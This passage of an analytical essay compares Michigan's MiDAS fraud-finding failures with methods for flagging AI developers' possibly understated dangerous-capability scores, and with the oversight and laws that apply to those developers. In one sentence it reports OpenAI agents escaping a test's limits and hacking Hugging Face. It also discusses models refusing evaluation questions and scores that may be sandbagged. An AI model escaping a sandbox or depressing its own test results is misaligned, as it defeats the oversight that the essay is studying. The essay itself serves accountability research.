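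People then had 30 days to appeal. If they missed the deadline and did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It cleared him in September and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

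The federal court saw no inherent problem in using income spreading to investigate a possible overpayment. But fraud requires intent, which an average cannot show, and the court described a finding of fraud based only on a conflict with averaged wages as "neither fair nor impartial".

### What Michigan's reviews found

MiDAS was involved in fraud findings against 67,740 people, according to a state list cited by the federal court. The agency stopped making automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases.

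The most widely reported result is a 93 percent error rate, which the Associated Press (2017) attributed to Representative Sander Levin, who had requested the inquiry. That rate came from the first part of the review, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

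The full review gave a lower but still very high rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made without an investigator. The state also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 cases, which the computer had flagged and an investigator had then taken up. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent.

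A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most reversals, the state concluded that people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, regardless of the facts of the case.

Income spreading also raised the reversal rates. Partway through the agency's review of the cases with some staff involvement, 72 percent of reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. The reversal rates therefore measure how often the agency lacked enough evidence of fraud. The share of people who had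 done nothing wrong was lower, though the reviews do not show by how much.

The agency did even worse on appeal, where only 8 percent of fraud findings survived, according to the state's auditor (Michigan Public, 2016). But people with good evidence are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all findings was probably lower than this figure suggests.

Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to another technical problem besides averaging, a fault in importing data that meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

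The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,200 people joined it, according to Bridge Michigan, or roughly one in 20 of those on the state's list. A judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended.

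### Why agencies put the burden on the individual

The agencies had some good reasons to ask people to disprove an estimate. A worker usually knows which weeks they worked, while an agency may have to write to several employers to find out, and some will not answer. Businesses already have to keep records for tax purposes, so producing them takes a salon owner much less work than reconstructing a year's sales would take the state.

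An agency also needs to respond when people ignore its letters. Otherwise, anyone with something to hide has a reason to ignore them. The IRS had this problem when it sent letters to 483 partnerships and did not audit those that never replied. Benefit fraud is also a serious problem. Bridge Michigan reports that the same Michigan agency paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the pandemic.

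These reasons are much stronger for Italy's sector studies than for the other two schemes. An Italian business had to keep accounts, and its owner could see the estimate before filing. A benefit recipient might have no reason to keep payslips for years, and often had to prove that they had earned nothing in a given week, the kind of negative fact that concerned the European court.

Michigan also had a less persuasive reason for automating. One of its contractors recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them. Some reluctance was reasonable, since the penalty was four times the overpayment.

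### When an estimate can count as evidence

The first requirement is that the estimate measure what the legal decision depends on. Robodebt and MiDAS could estimate annual or quarterly pay almost perfectly, but eligibility depended on pay in a particular fortnight or week. Either agency could easily have tested its method on a few hundred people with known weekly wages by averaging those wages and counting how many false debts appeared.

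The agency should also have evidence beyond the flag, just as an auditor needs documents to support an explanation. In the Michigan example, one weekly pay record would have resolved the case. If an employer refuses to provide one, the agency still doesn't know when the person worked. It could use its legal powers to get the record or ask the claimant for bank statements, but it shouldn't treat the missing record as proof of fraud.

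A chance to answer has little value unless the person receives and understands the question. An agency can reasonably draw some conclusion if a business owner receives a clear letter with the calculation attached and doesn't reply, but almost none if the owner never read an email about an online account. The consequences should matter too, so a missed deadline might justify a provisional tax bill that the person can still correct, but hardly a finding of deliberate fraud with a fourfold penalty.

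Human involvement clearly helps only under some conditions. Michigan's investigators did better than the computer alone, but the state reversed 44 percent of the findings in cases they handled. Investigators may have received harder or stronger cases, so their reversal rate is not directly comparable with the computer's. According to the federal court, staff could make fraud findings by following the same decision rules as the software. A person who applies those rules to the same averaged wages will usually reach the same wrong answer. A reviewer needs other evidence and the authority to close a case to be useful.

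Finally, people need a way to correct a mistake before it costs them money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally not recover a debt while someone disputes it. It also recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. Publishing them would carry little risk here, because recipients can't easily change what their employers report.

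Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later faced a class action from workers who complained that, during the pandemic, it had ordered them to repay benefits before it resolved their protests or appeals. The agency agreed to seek $55 million for a settlement, according to its *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024). A judge had paused the collection of overpayments and lifted the order only when the settlement became final in May 2025, the agency reported in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

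## Predicting a dangerous-capability score and judging the difference

The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS could have tested averaging on people whose weekly pay they already knew. Similarly, someone who wants to predict an AI model's score on a dangerous-capability test can check how well their method would have predicted the published scores of earlier models. The typical error in those predictions helps determine how far a reported score must be from the predicted one to justify a question.

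### Choosing the inputs

The most convenient input is an index of general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. Many of the models had not taken the same tests, so the researchers assumed that each model has a single level of ability, C, that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and that the gap between them determines the score:

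score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score on that benchmark rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

The research organization Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It also publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows what a model with a given index value should score, so a checker can read the expected scores for those benchmarks directly from the curves.

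The index should leave out the score under check and, if possible, the developer's other figures. This is difficult. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), for example, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a separate index, but took several of the results from developers' own system cards. Outside testers are a better source. They include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private companies such as Irregular.

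Earlier models from the same developer also help predict a score, because developers have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second factor that roughly separates models good at working with tools from models good at vision and mathematics. If a developer's last three models each scored 5 points below expectation on a virology test with images, another 5-point shortfall is unremarkable. But a developer that had understated every score would get the same allowance, much as WorldCom's steady cost ratio reassured its auditor.

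The checker also has to compare scores from similar test conditions. Some cyber evaluations count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, while others allow only one. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would score 20 percent with one attempt and about 93 percent with 12, if the attempts are independent.

A model's score also depends on how much text it may process. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited models to 2.5 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) per task on a set of short cyber tasks, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. The limit on larger simulated networks was 100 million tokens, and a higher one would probably still have improved results.

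Comparing scores by model name can be misleading because versions that share a name can score differently. AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. According to Epoch AI, some people who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks were looking at results from the early version.

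### How closely dangerous skills follow general ability

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are fairly strongly correlated. Epoch AI calculates a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The median correlation with the general index is 0.90, but one benchmark's correlation is only 0.46, and the index includes the benchmarks it is compared with.

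Correlations also look higher when the models compared span many years, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. A checker who compares leading models released within a year of each other should expect a weaker correlation.

Ho and colleagues report that their index explained, on average, 71 percent of the variation in individual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. They had used the same scores to fit the index, so it would probably predict new scores less accurately.

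The best recent evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns cyberattacks. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software engineering, a broader skill. But a model can be stronger in one area than another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), but similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026).

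Epoch AI's cyber index shows a larger departure from the trend in scores over time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A correct score can therefore be far from the trend. These results are also a weak basis for predicting biology scores, because a developer may have kept relevant papers out of the training data.

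General ability is a poor predictor of how a model *tends* to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behavior. A checker should therefore use the method only for tests of what a model can do.

The expectation can also fail if it comes from a different kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent success. Predictions from the general index were 33 times the figure OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's figure. Such a gap can arise without any misreporting, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using multiple-choice biology questions to predict how much a model helps novices in a laboratory could lead to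 the same mistake.

### A reported score of 48

Suppose 20 earlier models have published scores, out of 100, on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Their values on a general-ability index run from about 143 to 157 and average 150. Regression gives this line:

expected score = 42 + 2 × (index − 150)

A new model has an index value of 160, so the checker expects it to score 62. Its developer reports 48, a difference of −14 points. The line predicts 48 for a model with an index value of 153, so the new model's reported score is lower than the line predicts for several of its predecessors.

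The earlier models' scores typically fell about 6 points above or below the line. In this example, general ability explains about 71 percent of the variation in scores, the same as the lower of Ho and colleagues' two averages.

The error in predicting a new model's score is larger than 6 points, because 20 models are not enough to fix the height and slope of the line exactly. The standard formula allows for both:

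prediction error = 6 × √(1 + 1/20 + 0.25) ≈ 6.8 points

The 1/20 reflects uncertainty about the line's height. The 0.25 is the *leverage* term, which reflects uncertainty about the line's slope and grows as the new model moves away from the average. To calculate it, the checker squares the new model's distance from the average (10² = 100) and divides by the sum of the earlier models' squared distances, here 400. For a model at the average index value of 150, the term would be zero and the prediction error about 6.1 points. At 170, the error would be about 8.6 points. The most capable new models are usually beyond the range of earlier ones, so the checker can rarely avoid this extra error.

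The reported score is about two prediction errors below the expected score. If the report were correct, a score this low would occur about 3 percent of the time.

### Choosing a threshold for the example

The checker flags only scores that are too low, so to flag no more than 5 percent of correct reports, it needs a threshold of 1.73 prediction errors, or about 12 points. (With a very large sample, the threshold would be 1.645 errors.) The checker therefore flags the 14-point shortfall.

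The same threshold would catch a 10-point understatement only about 39 percent of the time. The differences would then be centered on −10, so fewer than half would fall below −12. The table shows the effect of other thresholds.

| Investigation threshold | Correct reports flagged | 10-point understatements caught | 20-point understatements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 points | 17% | 68% | 97% |
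| 11.9 points | 5% | 39% | 88% |
| 19.7 points | 0.5% | 8% | 52% |

As before, the share of flags that are right depends on the base rate of understatement, which nobody knows for AI reports. If 5 percent of reports were understated by 10 points and the rest were correct, about 29 percent of the flags from the 12-point threshold would be right. If 20 percent were understated, about 66 percent of the flags would be right.

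A developer's report usually contains many scores. If the checker runs ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a completely correct report has a 40 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The checker could lower that chance to about 5 percent by using the strictest threshold in the table, but would then catch very few 10-point understatements.

Averaging the ten differences may work better if the checker suspects that all the scores are low. However, the errors would not be independent, because if the new model's index value is too high, all ten expectations will be too high. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the average would have an error of about 5 points, and the checker would catch a 10-point understatement across all ten tests about 59 percent of the time. That is better than 39 percent, but a smaller improvement than one might expect from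 using ten tests.

The index value itself can be quite uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an index value of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. On the line in this example, an equally wide range could lower the expectation by 5 points or raise it by almost 9. The 6-point spread already includes some of this uncertainty, since the earlier models' index values were uncertain too, but a new model often has results from fewer tests, which can make its value less certain. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* explains that Epoch AI has since changed its method to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates.

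The 20 models are also unlikely to be independent pieces of evidence, because several may be versions of one another and a few companies probably made most of them. The prediction error of 6.8 points is therefore somewhat optimistic.

### When a low score would matter

The closest equivalent of a material error in an AI score is an understatement that keeps a model below a safety threshold it should have crossed.

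Suppose the developer in the example has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more. The expected score of 62 would require them, but the reported score of 48 does not. An understatement of 12 points or more would be material, because the true score would be at least 60. If the developer had set the threshold at 85, a 14-point understatement would not by itself change whether the safeguards were required.

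With an investigation threshold of 12 points, the checker would miss a 12-point understatement about half the time, just as the furniture maker's auditor would with a threshold equal to the misstatement. Limiting both misses and false alarms to 5 percent would require a prediction error of about 3.5 points, roughly half the current error.

A developer might not state a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10 percent for quantitative risk thresholds. The developer had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger safeguards.

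OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks likewise describes abilities instead of a score. While still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Under a rule like this, low scores matter when the developer uses them to help rule a capability out. A checker could identify the scores a developer relies on to place its model below a threshold, and treat a large difference in one of them as potentially material. Several smaller differences could also be material together if the developer relies on all of those tests. An understated cyber score would matter much less for a model that the company already treats as Critical.

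### When compute estimates were too high

Before a model is available to test, an outsider might try to predict its ability from the amount of computation used to train it. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and outsiders often publish estimates of the amount used. However, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high.

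According to a passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases considerably fewer. A commenter in the thread points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

An error of this kind could easily produce a false alarm. Suppose scores on a test rise by 15 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and an outsider estimates three times the computation actually used. The expected score will be about 7 points too high. A correct score 5 points below the line would then appear to be 12 points below it, enough for a flag in the example above.

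If the estimates were three times too high for every model, including the earlier ones, the errors would cancel out. Errors distort the comparison when they are larger for one developer or for newer models. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. An expectation based only on computation would soon be out of date, even if the estimates were perfect.

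This is a good reason to prefer measures that outsiders can take themselves by running the model. Similarly, an auditor would rather count a hotel's rooms than estimate the number from the building's size.

Developers could publish better inputs, and some have started to. OpenAI shared the trend in its *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan shared Anthropic's a month later. Loss helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But it does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different cyber skills. The loss figures also come from the companies being checked.

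Outside assessors can't always share the better evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

### A cyber test that went from never to always

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both newer models broke in on every completed run, with their cyber safeguards turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026)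 reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

No sensible trend would have predicted this result. If every earlier model scored zero, regression predicts zero for the next model, with no apparent error. If a developer falsely reported that its model failed such a test, the report would match that prediction exactly, so the danger is that a false report goes unflagged.

The same problem affects hard tests more generally. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. That would make expected scores too low, so a checker would miss some understated scores. This is a serious weakness because dangerous-capability tests are often new and hard.

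All-or-nothing scoring can make progress look more sudden than it is. If an attack requires 30 steps and one failure ends it, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will finish the attack about 4 percent of the time. It will finish 55 percent of the time if its success rate per step is 98 percent, and 86 percent of the time if that rate is 99.5 percent. Real models can often retry a failed step, so this explains only part of the apparent suddenness.

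Partial scores are easier to predict than counts of complete attacks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the early Mythos Preview completed 22, according to AISI. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, so a checker who counted only complete attacks would have had a zero for every earlier model.

But partial scores can jump too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates by difficulty level on a test that involves real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy level, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium level and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard level. Neither model solved anything on the most difficult level, called Elite. A checker would have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol had some ability on the lower levels, but could hardly have predicted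 a gain of 49 points on the easy one.

### Whether the trends are too unstable to use

These jumps support the broader objection that AI is changing too fast for past results to produce a useful expectation. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow a little under threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

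Other measures have changed in similar ways. A Lyptus Research study found that AI's offensive cyber skills have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of general progress.

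However, these are mostly trends over time, while the proposed check uses the relationship between a model's general ability and its score on a particular test. If both start rising faster, that relationship can stay the same. The similar doubling times for cyber and software tasks are modest evidence that this can happen.

The relationship between the general-ability index and the dangerous-capability score may still change. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the units of a general-ability index depend on modeling assumptions, as with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as a rise from 115 to 130. A line that was straight until the index reached 157 could bend at 160, and the checker would find out only afterwards.

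One reply is to allow for a much larger error. Suppose the checker in the example doubles the assumed prediction error to about 13.7 points. The threshold rises to about 24 points, so the checker would no longer flag a reported score of 48 but would flag a score of 35. This check would catch only about 16 percent of 10-point understatements, but about 68 percent of 30-point ones. It would be of little use for close calls, but it could prompt a question about a score very far from the one predicted from general ability.

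In the recent cyber surprises, models did better than past trends implied. Surprises like these make expected scores too low, so reviewers can miss understated scores. They would not explain why a report was flagged for a low score. False alarms are more likely to come from models that are weak in one area for an innocent reason, such as a developer's focus on coding.

The instability objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the expected score as an estimate of the true one, or the absence of a flag as reassurance. It is a much weaker reason not to ask questions, since answering them is a small burden compared with a tax audit. For the reported score of 48, a checker using the original 12-point threshold could ask whether the model had refused some of the test questions, how many attempts it was allowed, and whether the developer had tested the version it released.

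## Who could follow up a flag on an AI developer's report

An auditor can refuse to sign off on a client's accounts until the client produces the invoices, and the IRS can summon a taxpayer's bank records. Someone who flags an AI developer's test score can usually only ask the developer about it. The developer may answer fully, partly or not at all, so a flag is much more useful to someone with the power to get an answer.

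### Evaluators and institutes that rely on agreement

Most of the non-public evidence that outsiders have seen came from agreements with developers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal version of that report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

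A developer can also give written assurances under an agreement. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" during METR's tests of GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that the measured results were not misleading. A written assurance is weaker evidence than a log file, but it commits the company to a specific claim that a later test could contradict.

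Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. No statute obliges a developer to give AISI a model, though a British minister confirmed on 3 December that AISI continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

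### What three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose reporting duties on leading developers. The table covers the rules most relevant to test results.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
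| What developers report | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and serious incidents | A safety framework and serious incidents | Test results and other documentation, on request, and serious incidents |
| Who may demand more | The attorney general, in an investigation | A new state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

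SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company whose testers simply prompted a model badly would therefore probably escape a penalty. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two.

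SB 53 may leave out more models than its drafters expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, according to Kaplan. If Kaplan's count includes the later stages of training, as the law's does, SB 53 did not require a report on those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law's ban on false statements about frontier models might not cover those cards.

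The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and its powers are much closer to a tax agency's. The AI Office can send a developer a formal request for information with a deadline, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents are not enough, the office can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

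Signatories of a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to send the AI Office a report on each covered model. The report should contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to establish a score, but they could easily show that a model was refusing to answer. The public does not receive the full report, so a reader who flags a result would have to persuade the office to examine it.

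Whistleblowers can supply evidence that outsiders wouldn't know to request, such as a higher score that the company chose not to publish. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The AI Office also accepts confidential reports. But a checker can't count on a whistleblower coming forward when a score looks odd, and the person who ran the test may have seen nothing wrong.

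### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of a follow-up so far concerns the speed of Anthropic's research rather than a test score. According to the public version of the company's August risk report, AI had sped up this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup above two still seemed plausible to the company.

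A factor of two matters because of the company's own safety policy. Anthropic reaches one of its thresholds if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI is a plausible cause, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

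METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but they did not ask to try those models and were not given the chance.

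The results appeared on 5 November in two documents. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes the evaluators' conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

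METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader could equally have pictured 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny but important, like the single cent that let a company meet analysts' forecasts.

In the second document, METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and its team was not unanimous. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible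 reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast.

An outside reader would probably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores made that argument untenable. Access here went beyond resolving a flag and revealed a problem that public data might never have flagged.

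### What Anthropic removed, and how it responded

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also listed the topics it could not discuss, so readers can tell which ones were left out.

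Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A financial auditor would not accept such a limit on a matter important to the audit opinion and could issue a qualified opinion if the client withdrew access, but METR could only report what had happened.

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

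On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, gave Anthropic one week to supply the full report or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that it broadly agreed with METR but would not share the omitted material, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

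Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable because the company's stated reason is an argument against publication, and it does not obviously apply to giving a committee a private copy. But a confidential copy could still leak, and Parliament has little practical power to make an American company hand over documents held in the United States.

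### A score of 25 percent that became 10

A dispute over a mathematics test shows that outside testing can explain a gap in results without establishing dishonesty. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems compiled by Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran the test itself, and the model solved about 10 percent.

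The two results came from different tests of different models. OpenAI tested a preview version with more computing power per problem, while the version it released was tuned for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI also used a newer, larger set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview on another benchmark, confirmed that the released model was different from the preview. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower result, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's.

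Neither figure was necessarily wrong, but a customer who expected the released model to score 25 percent would have been misled. A dangerous-capability score could also be too low if a developer tested an early version, or allowed it little computing power, and then released something stronger. In the 25 percent case, the model was on sale and the benchmark was an ordinary one, so anyone with the problems could test it. But a checker who doubts a virology score would often need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

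### A sequence of responses

Auditors and tax agencies have made most of the mistakes that a checker of AI reports could make. Their experience suggests starting with the steps that burden the developer least and taking more burdensome ones only if the difference remains.

| Step | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|
| Recheck the prediction | A mistake that the checker would have corrected in either direction, and that brings the difference below the threshold |
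| Ask a written question with a deadline | A specific answer that accounts for enough of the difference and that the checker can confirm |
| Request logs and test settings | Complete records of the published test that match the answer and show competent prompting with few refusals |
| Rerun the test independently | A result from the same version of the model, under conditions meant to bring out its full ability |
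| State a finding | A published statement of the size of any error, its cause if known, and what remains uncertain |

In the earlier example, a developer reports 48 on a virology test, the checker expected 62, and the developer has promised extra safeguards at 60. The recheck finds no mistake. The checker gives the developer two weeks to answer, and the developer replies that the model refused 16 of the 100 questions and that each refusal counted as wrong.

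The model therefore got 48 of the other 84 questions right, or 57 percent. If it had done equally well on the refused questions, it would have scored about 57. That leaves 5 points of the difference unexplained, well below the 12-point threshold. An auditor could normally stop here, because the refusals explain enough of the difference. But in this case they also mean that the published score understates what the model can do, and 57 is close to the level at which the developer must add safeguards.

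The 16 refusals do appear in the logs. An outside tester then tests a version of the model without safeguards, which scores 61. With 100 questions, the typical sampling error is about 5 points, so a new set of questions could easily give a result below 60. The checker can still state that the published score was 13 points lower than the same model's score without refusals, and that 61 meets the developer's own condition for extra safeguards. This evidence does not show that anyone meant to mislead.

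If the rerun had also produced a score near 48, the checker should report only that it found no understatement, since both testers might have failed to bring out the ability. If the developer had refused to provide logs or a suitable version, the checker should report that the difference remains unexplained.

A checker should also plan for developers who don't answer. Michigan treated silence as fraud, while the IRS let partnerships ignore its letters without consequence. A checker could announce beforehand that an unanswered question will lead to a public note and a referral to the AI Office or another body with the power to request information. It should also record why the flag justified an inquiry before anyone knows the result, so that the outcome effect doesn't lead people to blame the person who asked if the score is confirmed.

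### Random retests and a handful of developers

A checker could also retest some scores at random, as tax agencies do with returns, to learn how many normal-looking scores are wrong.

Suppose six developers each publish 40 dangerous-capability scores a year, and an outside body reruns four from each, chosen at random. If a developer has understated five of its 40 scores, the four retests have about a 43 percent chance of including at least one of them. Over two years, with the same number of understatements each year, the chance rises to about 67 percent. That could deter developers from understating scores, provided the outside body can detect an understatement when it reruns the test.

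The same retests would reveal much less about the base rate. If all 24 were accurate, the true share of understated scores could still be as high as about 12 percent. The uncertainty is probably greater, because one company's testing methods affect all its scores and the sample covers only six companies. A tax agency can average over thousands of unrelated taxpayers, which isn't possible with AI developers.

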